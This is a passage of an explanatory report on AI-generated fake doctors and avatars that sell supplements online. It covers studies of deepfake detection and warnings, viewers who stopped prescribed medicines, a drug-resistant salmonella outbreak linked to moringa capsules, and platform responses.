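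NutraIngredients' *FTC sues Amare over mental health supplement claims* (2026) describes another supplement case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amare, whose distributors promoted supplements on social media. An FTC official said the company "was aware" that some distributors were taking advantage of parents whose children had depression or anxiety. A company that knows about a claim can stop paying the person who makes it, even if it didn't order the claim.

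### Modern Antidote and its Amish saleswoman

Josemaria Silvestrini, the 28-year-old owner of another supplement brand, Modern Antidote, speaks openly about using AI characters. He sells a drink mix for just under $50 a jar. "Melanskia", an AI-generated Amish woman with more than 300,000 Instagram followers, promotes the mix by claiming that it removes "industrial waste" from the liver. According to The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, Silvestrini relies on more than three dozen independent creators to make the videos and post them from what look like personal accounts.

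Modern Antidote therefore operates much like Rosabella. The main difference is that Silvestrini has publicly connected himself to the avatars, whereas Ambrosia disputes its responsibility for what creators posted. His openness did little to inform Melanskia's followers, because her account did not disclose that she was AI-generated. One Amazon reviewer called the product an "AI SCAM". Silvestrini said he took such reactions seriously.

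He based the recipe on sulforaphane, a compound found in broccoli and kale, and hired a Californian laboratory to help manufacture the product. He is already selling it and claims that it affects microplastics in the body, but he has not yet tested this. He plans to do so in a clinical study once he can afford one.

The product has had few customers. Amish America's *Amish Instagram Influencer “Melanskia” Isn’t Real* puts sales at about 1,000 jars when the article appeared. That is less than $50,000 in revenue, before manufacturing and selling costs. Even if Melanskia's account had generated every sale, only about one follower in 300 would have bought a jar, so follower count is a poor guide to income.

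The Nod (2026) describes two other AI characters, a monk called Ming San and a 102-year-old Amazonian healer called Madre Ilyana, who both promote beetroot capsules from Beravia Health. The magazine's writer could not find out who was behind that company, whereas customers of Modern Antidote can find out who owns it.

### What AI changed

McGill Office for Science and Society's *Contrarians Are Selling You This Dietary Supplement on Telegram* covers an earlier fraud, carried out without AI video, in which impostors used the name of Pierre Kory, a real doctor, to sell weight-loss supplements. DeMille told 404 Media that people making AI videos borrow sales stories that have already worked for human wellness influencers.

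AI has made it much cheaper to try those stories out. At the $10 per video that the Chinese marketing firm quoted to the Times, Chang's $67,420 would pay for more than 6,700 videos, so one success of that size could cover thousands of failures. Timothy Caulfield, a health law researcher at the University of Alberta, told the Times that brands can cheaply try a huge range of avatars until one works. This favours people who make many videos and keep whatever sells, whether or not the advice is right.

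Marketers use the same approach for products other than pills. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products*, found crying AI-generated women in TikTok marketing for apps, including trackers for people taking GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic.

A false identity is also easier to abandon than a real one. An invented doctor has no reputation to lose and cannot be sued, and Sumter points out that an operator can replace one with a new face and a new channel at almost no cost. By contrast, Texas could name the fitness influencer Brittany Dawn Davis when it sued her in 2022. The state alleged that she had charged $92 to $300 for customised coaching that her clients did not receive (Fortune, 2023).

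A large following is harder to replace than a fake doctor. If the doctor is exposed as fake, the operator can keep posting to the same audience under another name, but the operator loses that audience if the platform removes the account. The operator also needs somewhere to receive the money. Amazon and TikTok Shop have to know which account to pay for each sale, even when they don't know who made the video.

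## Can viewers tell that the doctor is fake, and do warnings help?

People are slightly better than chance at telling AI-generated video from real footage. Warnings weaken the influence of a fake video, but many viewers still rely on what they heard in it. Researchers have hardly ever tested videos of fake doctors, so most of the evidence comes from studies of silent clips, written advice and invented scandals.

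### Telling AI video from real footage

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 US adults 18 short videos each and asked whether AI or a person had made each one. Half of the clips came from three AI generators: OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. The clips lasted five to nine seconds, played in a loop without sound, and showed everyday scenes about health, the environment and entertainment. For healthy eating, for example, the researchers asked the generators for a scene of someone preparing avocado toast.

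Participants were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the health clips, they recognised 67% of the AI videos but mistook 39% of the real ones for AI.

At that level of accuracy, most of the videos a viewer suspects are AI-generated could be real. Suppose one in ten health videos in someone's feed is AI-generated. Out of 1,000 videos, the person would flag 67 of the 100 AI ones, but also 351 of the 900 real ones, so about five in six of their suspicions would be mistaken. Outside an experiment, people are probably less suspicious, so they would wrongly flag fewer real videos but miss more AI ones.

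Xue and colleagues also measured confidence. On average, participants predicted their own score about right, but they ranked themselves nearly 13 percentile points too high against other people. The lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the top quarter expected 64% and got 82%. With only 18 clips per person, luck alone would produce most of the spread in scores. Participants couldn't have predicted that luck, so these gaps are weak evidence that the two groups differed in self-knowledge.

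People who were overconfident in their answers were also more willing to share the videos with family or friends, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of overconfidence. The link held when people thought a person had made the video, and reversed when they thought AI had. This is only a correlation, and participants were less willing to share the health clips than the others. A silent clip of avocado toast also gives viewers no reason to think of a relative with a health problem, so the findings may not explain much about why people share a fake doctor's advice.

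Studies conflict on whether older people are worse at spotting deepfakes. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, older participants were less accurate than younger ones but not correspondingly less confident. *When fakes feel real*, an October 2026 study of still images, found that people judged deepfake pictures to be more real than genuine ones, and that this bias was stronger in older adults. But in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, a 2023 experiment that asked people to pick out a single deepfake video after a warning, detection rose by 3.3 percentage points with each ten years of age, though most people of any age still failed. The technology has changed since the 2023 experiment, and the studies used different tasks, so these results don't show whether a 75-year-old is worse than a 40-year-old at spotting a fake doctor.

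How well people recognise AI video depends on how it was made. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people aged 18 to 70 36 silent clips of film-like scenes, historical footage and landscapes, each lasting 8 to 12 seconds. Overall accuracy was 60%. Participants recognised 79% of the clips in which a model called LTX Video had animated a still picture, 49% of those in which Wan VACE had extended real footage beyond its original frame, and 43% of those that Veo 3 had generated from a written description.

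Each technique had only six clips, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have shifted these figures a lot. Sarfraz and colleagues also report that participants generally tended to assume videos were AI-made, but the study's averages imply that participants called slightly more than half of the clips real.

### From scenery to a talking doctor

A fake doctor gives viewers more clues than a silent landscape does, because he talks and his lips have to match the words. Xue and colleagues removed the sound from their clips partly because many of the AI-generated ones had obvious mismatches between sound and picture. The experiments in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) also showed that flaws in AI-generated faces and voices lower a video's credibility in subtle but measurable ways. Viewers will lose these clues as the software improves.

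Deepfakes are also harder to spot in everyday life than in these experiments. Participants knew that some of the videos were AI-made, and their only task was to look for signs of it. Someone scrolling through videos is more likely to be thinking about the advice. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reviews earlier research that found people are worse at spotting deepfakes on a small screen, such as a phone, and when they agree with what the speaker says.

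The ability to spot deepfakes also varies between audiences. In *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*, a 2023 study of videos about climate change, students at one university recognised 80% of the deepfakes, while a sample of adults recognised 46%. Participants could also answer "cannot tell", so 46% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested the closest match to a fake doctor's video in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. They used Synthesia, a commercial avatar tool, to make a 53-second video of a woman talking on a podcast. UK participants were more likely to think it was a deepfake when she had a British accent than when she had an Indian one, by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that people notice flaws in an artificial voice more easily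 when they know the accent well. If so, a fake doctor supposedly from far away, like many of the healers on Instagram, may be harder to recognise as fake.

### Why the white coat works

A viewer who hears that turmeric can stop cancer can't test the claim at home. Baydili and colleagues write that people who can't assess a claim directly may judge it by signs of expertise, such as professional language, an institution's name or a clinical appearance. This is usually sensible, since most people who wear a white coat at work are trained for the job, but an avatar app can put the same coat on a fake doctor with no training.

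Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment by Xie and Li in which 120 participants judged health news written by AI. Participants found misleading items harder to detect when they came from an authoritative source and, in some conditions, when the wording was emotional. Because the experiment used news items, the result applies to the effect of a respected name, not of a doctor's face or white coat.

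AI-written medical advice can be convincing even without a fake doctor presenting it. In the MIT Media Lab's 2025 study *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people rated written answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online platform wrote some of the answers. A language model wrote the others, and physicians sorted these into accurate and inaccurate. Participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They rated the accurate AI answers higher than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. Many said they would follow the inaccurate advice, including advice that could have harmed them.

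When the researchers told participants that a doctor had given the accurate AI answers, trust rose further. A fake doctor video has both advantages, because a language model usually writes the script and an apparent physician delivers it. But the researchers used only text, so they did not measure how much a doctor's face would add.

Familiarity with technology may not help much. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, a November 2026 study that also used text, found that the format of false medical information affected how credible it seemed, and that having more experience with technology did not protect people.

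Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility of AI generated and human video doctors*, interviewed 594 adults in Changsha, China, about health videos and showed them pictures of presenters labelled as 25, 40 or 60 years old. Of these adults, 294 saw AI-generated doctors and 300 saw real people. On a scale from 3 to 15, the median credibility rating for the oldest doctor was 14 in both groups. The youngest scored 10 when AI-generated and 11 when real.

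Liu and colleagues conclude that AI doctors can help patients avoid age stereotypes, but their participants preferred the older doctor by a median of three points in both groups. That preference supports Harry Chang's preference for older-looking avatars in his supplement videos and fits the long careers that operators invent for their doctors.

The rating of 14 is more worrying because participants apparently gave this high rating to a doctor they knew was artificial. The researchers had checked that they could tell the AI doctors from human ones. But the videos covered harmless topics, such as how to sleep better, and nobody in them made a false claim or sold anything. The oldest participant was 69.

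### Warning people about a deepfake

Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether people ignore a video once they know it is fake. In their first two experiments, American participants watched a fictional local official apparently admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". Participants then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with zero meaning "impossible to say".

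In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14, and those who saw it with a warning gave an average of 0.62. A comparison group, who heard slot machine noise drown out the confession, gave an average of −0.29. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's influence, though this is a rough estimate from groups of fewer than 50 people.

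Some participants may not have believed the warning. But of the 75 people who received it in the first experiment, 52 said they thought the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still concluded from its content that Carter was guilty. One explained a guilty verdict by saying that "he admitted that he took the money".

Spearing and colleagues ran two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched the Synthesia woman say she had seen a local politician driving the car. In the second experiment, a voice introduced her to some participants as Dr Anjali Patel, a "respected local GP" (a family doctor), and to others as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions.

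The table shows effects on guilt ratings in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The figures for Spearing and colleagues are calculated from their published test statistics.

| Experiment | Comparison | Effect on belief in guilt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, 1 (175 people) | Deepfake with a warning, against a video with no audible confession | +0.96 |
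| Clark and Lewandowsky, 2 (275 people) | The same | +0.60 |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, 3 (223 people) | Deepfake with a warning, against a real video without one | −0.53 |
| Spearing and colleagues, 1 | Warning, against no warning | −0.76 |
| Spearing and colleagues, 2 | Warning, against no warning | −0.50 |
| Spearing and colleagues, 2 | Respected GP, against discredited socialite | +0.68 |

Warnings clearly helped, but in both of Spearing and colleagues' experiments, people who had received the warning still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than people who had never seen the video. Even together, a warning and the unflattering introduction removed only about half of the effect the video had with the respected GP and no warning.

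Introducing the woman as a respected GP made no difference to whether people thought the video was a deepfake, but it made them consider her information more reliable. A title may therefore increase trust in what a fake doctor says without making the video look more real. The experiment can't show how much of this effect came from "Dr", because in the other version she had a criminal record. She was also giving evidence about a car, so her medical training wasn't relevant.

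The warning worked better against the GP (about 0.7 standard deviations) than against the socialite (about 0.3). Spearing and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since deepfakes of trusted people can do the most damage. The difference may also be because people had less trust in the socialite to begin with.

### Would a warning work the same way for health advice?

All these videos were about alleged wrongdoing by fictional people. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some participants may have treated the video as part of a story they had been asked to judge. If a fictional official confesses in that story, it may be reasonable to answer that he did it, so the results could make people look more gullible than they are.

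Health advice also differs from an accusation in a way that could make warnings less effective. The woman on the podcast was the only witness against the politician, so if she never existed, there is no evidence for the accusation. A claim about blood pressure is true or false no matter who makes it, so someone who learns that the doctor is AI-generated can reasonably think the advice might still be right, especially if the script cites studies. However, they can look the claim up, which participants could not do with an invented car crash.

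Spearing and colleagues offer another explanation for the lasting influence. People dislike gaps in their understanding of an event, and if they reject the witness's account, they no longer know who was driving. This may also apply to patients, because a person with joint pain who rejects a fake doctor's explanation is left without one. Nobody in these experiments had a personal reason to want the video to be true.

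The wording and size of the warning also matter. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds, and its text also described the content as "likely to be false". AI labels are often missing from social media posts. When present, they are usually much less prominent than this warning and don't indicate whether the advice is true.

General warnings can make people doubt real videos as well as fake ones. Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants only that deepfakes exist. These participants were no more likely to think that the fake video was fake, but they believed the confession less, even when the video was real. Participants who saw a real video with a warning that it was a deepfake were also less inclined to believe it than people who saw it unlabelled. A platform that wrongly labelled a real doctor's video could therefore undermine good advice.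 Labelling only some fakes may also lead people to trust whatever has no label, although Spearing and colleagues note that the research on this is mixed.

### Is a deepfake more persuasive than text?

In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), Ching, Twomey and colleagues argue that fear of deepfakes goes well beyond the evidence. They searched for peer-reviewed studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour, and found 22 published up to April 2024. Only six compared deepfakes with another format, such as text. In two of these, participants found the deepfake more vivid and credible. In the other four, deepfakes were not clearly more credible or more likely to create false memories.

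The newer warning experiments don't resolve this objection, because neither team gave a group of participants the same accusation in writing. A written confession by John Carter might have worked just as well. Ching and colleagues accept that both deepfakes and text can influence people, but doubt that deepfakes have a special power to do so. A video may still be worth making for a supplement seller even if it is no more convincing than an article, because few people use TikTok to read articles.

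The closest thing to a test with health advice is *Effects of Health related Deepfakes on Misperceptions*, an experiment by Jiyoung Lee and Michael Hameleers about cancer prevention. People who watched a deepfake held more false beliefs afterward than people who read the same kind of disinformation as text, but they were no more or less inclined to check the facts. Baydili and colleagues point out that the difference in beliefs was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for what participants had believed beforehand. This adjustment is legitimate and can make a comparison more precise, but a result that depends on it is fragile, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

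None of the 22 studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed measured effects after a delay. This is a serious gap for research on warnings, because people may remember a claim longer than their reason for rejecting it. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. A viewer might dismiss a fake doctor's remedy because of the AI label, but remember only the remedy a month later.

### Does knowing that advice comes from AI reduce trust?

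People find medical advice less credible when they are told it comes from AI, but the difference is usually modest. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026) had 1,502 US adults read conversations in which someone asked for medical advice. The same advice was attributed to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, depending on the group. In the scenarios about cholesterol and chest pain, readers rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at an average of 3.53 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT.

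Whether the advice fitted common sense mattered about as much. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, although both were accurate. The gap was wider for chest pain than for cholesterol. A fake doctor may therefore hardly need the credential when recommending fruit and gentle exercise, but could depend on it much more when claiming that high blood pressure is healthy.

The people most drawn to alternative remedies may also react differently to an AI label. Landrum and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as that home remedies are often better than what a doctor prescribes. Those who agreed more tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18), and there was no such link for ChatGPT, so it is too early to conclude that labels backfire with this group.

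Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who could not say where the advice had come from. That makes sense in a study of how people react to a source, but it means the results apply only to people who noticed the source. Many people watching on a phone may not notice it.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), another experiment with written advice, varied the label independently of the text's real author. Baydili and colleagues report that readers trusted text from a language model more than text by people, but trusted text labelled as human more than text labelled as AI. An AI label on a fake doctor's video might remove some of the credibility that a fluent script adds.

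### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have shown older viewers videos of fake doctors making false claims, with and without a warning. Spearing and colleagues' participants were as old as 82, but their average age was about 44, and they had all signed up to an online research panel. People aged 75 who join such panels are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age.

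A useful study would recruit people over 65 through clinics or community centres as well as online, along with a younger group for comparison. They would scroll through a realistic feed on their own phones, without knowing that the study was about AI. One of the videos would contain a false health claim, and the researchers would vary how it appeared:

| What participants see | What a comparison with the unlabelled doctor would show |
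| --- | --- |
| An AI-generated doctor with no label | – |
| The same avatar and script, with no medical title or white coat | How much the credential adds |
| The doctor with an ordinary AI label | Whether current labels help |
| The doctor with a notice that no such doctor exists | Whether it works better to challenge the credential |
| The same script as a written post by the doctor | Whether video adds anything |
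| An unrelated video | How far the claim changes beliefs at all |

None of these experiments tested a notice saying that the doctor doesn't exist, so it is worth testing. A video labeled as AI could still have a real physician behind the avatar, as at the Mayo Clinic. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, changing the speaker's reputation had at least as much effect as the deepfake warning. They caution against discrediting people in real deepfakes because it could harm the reputation of someone who never said the words. That concern doesn't apply to an invented doctor.

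The researchers would need about 400 people in each group, or 2,400 across all six, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. They would need more to compare older and younger viewers reliably. The researchers should also include some true claims, to see whether the labels reduce belief in good advice.

*Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) used openly AI-generated presenters to correct false beliefs among people with low literacy, and included a group that saw no video. It measured belief before the video, immediately afterwards, and again two and three weeks later. A study of fake doctors could measure belief at the same points, and also record whether people searched for the claim or clicked on a product.

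The false claim would have to be harmless, for example that a certain fruit improves night vision, because the work on warnings suggests that correcting the claim afterwards, as researchers normally do, may not fully undo its effect. Researchers therefore could not test the claims that matter most, such as Dr. Claire Whitmore's about blood pressure, and even a very good experiment could not show directly how many people would stop taking their pills.

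## What harm have fake AI doctors done?

Viewers of fake AI doctors have written that they stopped or refused prescribed medicines, but no published medical case seems to trace an injury or death to one of these videos. The evidence is strongest that people saw the videos, and gets progressively weaker that they believed them, changed their behaviour or were injured.

### From watching to acting

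Judging by the view counts, many people almost certainly see these videos, but the harm also depends on how the views are spread. Researchers tracked the browsing of more than 1,000 US adults for four weeks, according to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*. Only 13% visited any website with low-credibility health information. A tenth of the participants made more than three-quarters of those visits, and older adults made a disproportionate share.

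According to a summary of *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited*, low-credibility content made up about 10% of health views on YouTube, compared with 3% on the web. The data date from late 2023, before most of the known fake doctors appeared. If the audience for fake doctors is as concentrated as the audience for low-credibility health content, most people are at little risk, while a small group watches fake doctors repeatedly.

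Acting on health information from social media is fairly common. In a 2022 survey, 17% of US social media users said they used such information to make decisions about their health (Chandrasekaran, Sadiq T and Moustakas, *Racial and Demographic Disparities in Susceptibility to Health Misinformation on Social Media*, 2024). The figure was 21.6% in a 2024 survey, according to Drug Topics' *Social Media Shapes Health Decisions Despite Widespread Distrust* (2026). These decisions could include harmless ones, such as eating more vegetables. In the 2022 survey, people aged 65 to 74 had about 40% lower odds of using the information this way than adults under 35, so the older people whom many fake doctors address may be more cautious than average.

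### What viewers wrote

The best evidence of changed behaviour comes from viewers' comments. Sumter read 15,000 of them, and the most detailed story came from a 72-year-old man with diabetes. In May 2026 he thanked Dr. Claire Whitmore, the fake cardiac surgeon on YouTube, for a video about a natural remedy for high blood pressure that was supposedly better than his pills. A month later he wrote that his wife and children thought he was overdoing it, and that he planned to stop his heart medicines in secret. Under nine more videos, he described adding supplements, powders and breathing exercises. In his last comment, he wrote that he had halved his blood pressure medicine and stopped his statins, and that his real doctor had found out and was unhappy.

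The table gives the other comments Sumter quotes that mention a specific treatment.

| Viewer | What they reported | Change to prescribed treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone taking statins | Went back to a tablespoon of olive oil | Stopped the drug |
| Someone who had a stroke in December | Wants to "go natural" | Refused a statin |
| Someone writing about a woman whose doctor fears another stroke | "I have refused the statin" | Refused a statin |
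| A 62-year-old, four months after a heart attack | Follows the advice and hopes to come off some or all of seven drugs | None yet |
| A 72-year-old on three blood pressure drugs | Will add celery and report back in a month | None mentioned |
| Someone chewing two cloves a day | Better blood pressure readings, but another minor stroke | None mentioned |

Including the man with diabetes, two viewers had cut or stopped a prescribed drug and two had refused one. Sumter writes that the comments make it clear that people are going off their medication, but he doesn't publish how many of the 15,000 said so.

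Anyone can write a comment, including the channel's operators. They apparently deleted bad reviews of their e-book and could have deleted critical comments too. The diabetic man's comments are harder to dismiss because they cover several months and end with his doctor's disapproval, which someone inventing praise for the channel would have little reason to add.

A truthful comment can also mislead readers about cause. A person who already dislikes statins may look for a doctor who agrees, and would have refused the drug anyway. The diabetic man seems to have found the channel before making his plan, which is better evidence that the videos influenced him. He may still have had doubts about his pills before he watched them.

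Comments are even less useful for establishing injury. The viewer who chewed cloves had a stroke twelve days after starting, but had already had at least one stroke and didn't mention stopping any medicine. The worst outcomes may also be missing, since people who die or become severely disabled are unlikely to comment.

### What people risk by stopping

Statins lower cholesterol and reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In the SPARCL trial, about 4,700 people who had recently had a stroke or mini-stroke took either a high dose of the statin atorvastatin or a placebo. Over about five years, 11.2% of the statin group had a stroke, compared with 13.1% of the placebo group. Refusing the drug would lead to roughly two extra strokes for every 100 such patients over that period.

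In the SPRINT trial, aiming for a lower blood pressure reduced deaths among older people. But the trial excluded people with diabetes and compared two treatment targets, so it can't show exactly what the 72-year-old risked by halving his medicine. Suddenly stopping some heart drugs, such as beta blockers, is also dangerous.

These figures help explain why the harm could be real but hard to see. If 1,000 people like those in SPARCL refused a statin, about 19 more would have a stroke within five years. But about 112 would have a stroke even with the drug, and no doctor could tell which strokes were due to the refusal.

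### The contaminated moringa capsules

Government investigators have documented illnesses from Rosabella's moringa capsules, the product Pamela Wundrow told the Times she had bought. According to the final *Investigation Update* (2026) from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ten people in eight states caught one of two outbreak strains of salmonella. Three went to hospital and nobody died. Seven of the eight people officials interviewed said they had taken the capsules.

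The true number of illnesses was probably much higher, because many people recover without being tested. Food Safety News' *FDA closes investigation into Salmonella outbreak traced to moringa powder* (2026) cites a CDC estimate of 29 undetected cases for every confirmed one. That ratio would imply about 300 illnesses, but it is a general estimate for salmonella outbreaks.

The bacteria were resistant to all the antibiotics that doctors commonly recommend for salmonella. Most samples also carried NDM-1, a gene that can make bacteria resistant even to carbapenems, a group of powerful antibiotics. The CDC describes this as the first documented US salmonella outbreak with that gene. Most people recover from salmonella without antibiotics, but a patient who needed them would have had few options.

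The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees food and supplements in the US, recommended a recall of all Rosabella moringa capsules. On 13 February 2026, Ambrosia Brands recalled only certain lots, according to FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Extensively Drug-Resistant Salmonella* (2026). Online shops including TikTok Shop and Amazon had sold them in the United States and dozens of other countries. The company said in its recall notice that it had stopped buying moringa powder from the supplier of those lots.

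Investigators never found where the contamination began. FDA's *Salmonella Newport and Salmonella Kentucky/Moringa Leaf/Feb 2026* (2026) reports that one of 22 product samples, an unopened one from a sick person's home, tested positive and matched the outbreak strain. The powder came from a single supplier. Inspectors at one firm, whose name the FDA has blacked out, found ten problems, including some with ingredient testing and sanitation. Another firm refused to let inspectors in.

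The salmonella made the capsules dangerous, and advertising exposed more people to it by helping to sell them. If fake doctors had persuaded a fifth of Rosabella's moringa customers to buy, for example, about two of the ten confirmed cases might not have happened without them, assuming those customers wouldn't have bought another contaminated brand. Other brands of moringa had caused an earlier outbreak that sickened 65 people and put 14 in hospital, according to Food Safety News' *New outbreak traced to moringa capsules under investigation* (2026).

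Nobody knows the real share. The AI doctors in Humann's lawsuit against Ambrosia promoted beetroot products, and neither the lawsuit nor the government reports connect a patient to a video. The ten patients were aged 61 to 78, and nine were women, which fits the Times's view that supplement advertisers were targeting older women. But ten cases are very few, and older people are more likely to become seriously ill with salmonella and therefore to get tested. Officials asked patients what they had eaten. Also asking where they had heard of the capsules would have provided some of the missing evidence.

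### Money, reputations and confused patients

No one seems to have published a total for the money people have lost to fake AI doctors. Each buyer often loses only a small amount, such as $89 for Dr. Claire's e-book, so few will go to the police or a lawyer. A company's revenue is a poor estimate of the losses, because some customers never saw a fake doctor and others may be happy with what they bought.

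The harm to impersonated doctors is easier to attribute. Copying Professor Taylor-Robinson's likeness, for instance, wronged him whether or not anyone believed the videos or took a capsule. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* says that affected clinicians have spent hours trying to get such videos removed and defending their reputations. Published accounts of their distress are individual stories, so they don't show how many doctors it affects or how long it lasts.

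Patients' confusion is also plausible but poorly measured. Frankie Swords, England's National Medical Director, reported it but gave no numbers. In the US survey that Chandrasekaran and colleagues analysed, 20% of social media users said they used information from social media in discussions with their health care provider. Clinicians therefore probably hear some of the fake doctors' claims, but patients may not mention the source or may hide what they are doing, as the diabetic man did.

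### Are fake doctors eroding trust in medicine?

*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption* proposes that repeated exposure to deepfakes will make people trust real doctors less. It cites a survey of 5,041 US adults in which those who reported seeing a lot of health misinformation on social media were supposedly 1.66 times more likely to have low trust in the health care system.

The trust figure does not appear in the cited paper by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who did not examine trust. They do report an odds ratio of 1.66, but it compares people aged 65 to 74 with those under 35 on whether they found it hard to judge health information on social media. The trust figure may come from a different analysis, perhaps a 2025 paper by Stimpson and colleagues on perceived misinformation and trust in health care, or it may be a mistake.

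Even if the figure is right, "1.66 times more likely" exaggerates the difference, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. If 30% of other people had low trust, an odds ratio of 1.66 would mean that about 42% of people who reported a lot of misinformation did, or 1.4 times the share.

More importantly, this is a correlation, and the data are from 2022, before the first reports of fake AI doctors. The survey asked people how much of the health information they saw on social media they *thought* was false. Someone who believed Dr. Claire would not count her videos as false, while someone who distrusted vaccines might count official advice about them. Distrust could therefore have led people to report more false information, rather than resulting from it.

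Singh and Langford (2026) acknowledge both problems in *Perceptions of health misinformation on social media*, which analyses a 2024 survey. Among people with a lot of trust in the health care system, 31% thought that a lot of the health information they saw on social media was false, compared with 39% of everyone else. The survey can't show whether the less trusting group saw more misinformation or was more sceptical.

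General wariness may explain much of the connection. In *Variation in Trust in Cancer Information Sources*, which used the 2022 survey, people who perceived a lot of misinformation were less likely to have high trust in cancer information from government health agencies. But they were also less likely to trust what family, friends and religious leaders told them about cancer. The study found no clear difference in trust in doctors, although its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

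Some experimental evidence shows that deepfakes can reduce trust, but it comes from politics. Vaccari and Chadwick found in an experiment that a political deepfake was more likely to leave people uncertain than to deceive them, and that this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. Less trust in medical videos on TikTok might even be healthy. It would be much worse if patients also stopped trusting their own doctors, so future surveys should measure trust in each separately.

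### Does AI add harm, or replace older misinformation?

In their October 2026 review, Baydili and colleagues found a "significant dearth of evidence" connecting AI-generated misinformation, including medical deepfakes, to clinical harm or lasting changes in behaviour. They note that a gap in the literature they reviewed doesn't necessarily mean no research exists. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption* refers to "documented cases" of patients who abandoned treatment after watching deepfake doctors, but it cites a Full Fact investigation and an article by the head of the American Medical Association, not medical records or case reports.

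Sumter thinks it is reasonable to conclude that there is real harm, given billions of views and the known dangers of not taking prescribed medicine. Dr. Claire's blood pressure video had 1.1 million views. If one view in 10,000 led someone like SPRINT's older participants to switch from the lower target to the higher one, 110 people would switch. Given SPRINT's 2.6-percentage-point difference in death rates, that would mean about three extra deaths over three years. At one view in 1,000, it would be about 29. Nobody knows the true rate, and it could be lower than either of these.

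AI may mostly replace misinformation that people used to make themselves. People sold fake cures and distrusted statins long before avatars existed, and viewers who spend an hour watching Dr. Claire can't spend that hour watching a human quack. The browsing study found that people who already believed false health claims were more likely to visit low-credibility sites. If the same people watch fake doctors, many of them might have found similar advice elsewhere.

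But AI videos may also replace good advice. When Sumter searched YouTube for "senior health tips", AI-generated videos far outnumbered those made by real people, so without them a viewer might have found a real physician. AI-made misinformation could also be more convincing than what it replaces. Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment in which 697 participants rated false tweets written by the language model GPT-3 as true more often than false tweets written by people. That result may not apply to a 40-minute video, since tweets are short texts.

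Most AI-generated falsehoods may do little damage. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) assessed 112 fact-checked claims that involved, or may have involved, AI. They judged that 46 had substantial potential to contribute to a specific harm and 66 had little or none. For 24 of those 66, the reason was that too few people believed them. But 71 of the 112 claims concerned politics. People who believe a fake video of a politician often can't do much about it, whereas someone who believes Dr. Claire can decide not to take their pills.

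Fake doctors have therefore probably harmed some people. How much harm AI has *added* is much less certain, because that depends on what those people would otherwise have watched.

A platform could test whether fake AI doctors add harm or mostly replace older misinformation by working with researchers who have access to pharmacy records. They would recruit adults over 60 who take statins or blood pressure drugs and have watched fake doctors, and ask for permission to see their prescription refills. For six months, the platform would stop recommending fake doctors to a randomly chosen half. If fake doctors mostly replace older misinformation, this half would watch more human-made misinformation instead, and both halves would stop taking their medicines at about the same rate. If the people who kept their usual recommendations stopped at a higher rate, that would show that fake doctors add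 harm.

If 10% of people with the usual recommendations stopped a drug within six months, the study would need about 13,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9% in the other group. Measuring effects on strokes and deaths directly would take longer and require far more people, but the researchers could estimate them from the number who stopped each drug and the results of trials such as SPARCL.

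## What do platforms and AI toolmakers do about these accounts?

TikTok, Meta and YouTube all have rules that fake AI doctors break, and each company has removed or labelled some of the videos. In many known cases, the company acted only after a journalist or fact-checker wrote to it. The companies that make AI video tools can hide a mark in the output, but this helps only if somebody checks for it.

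### Which rules cover an invented doctor?

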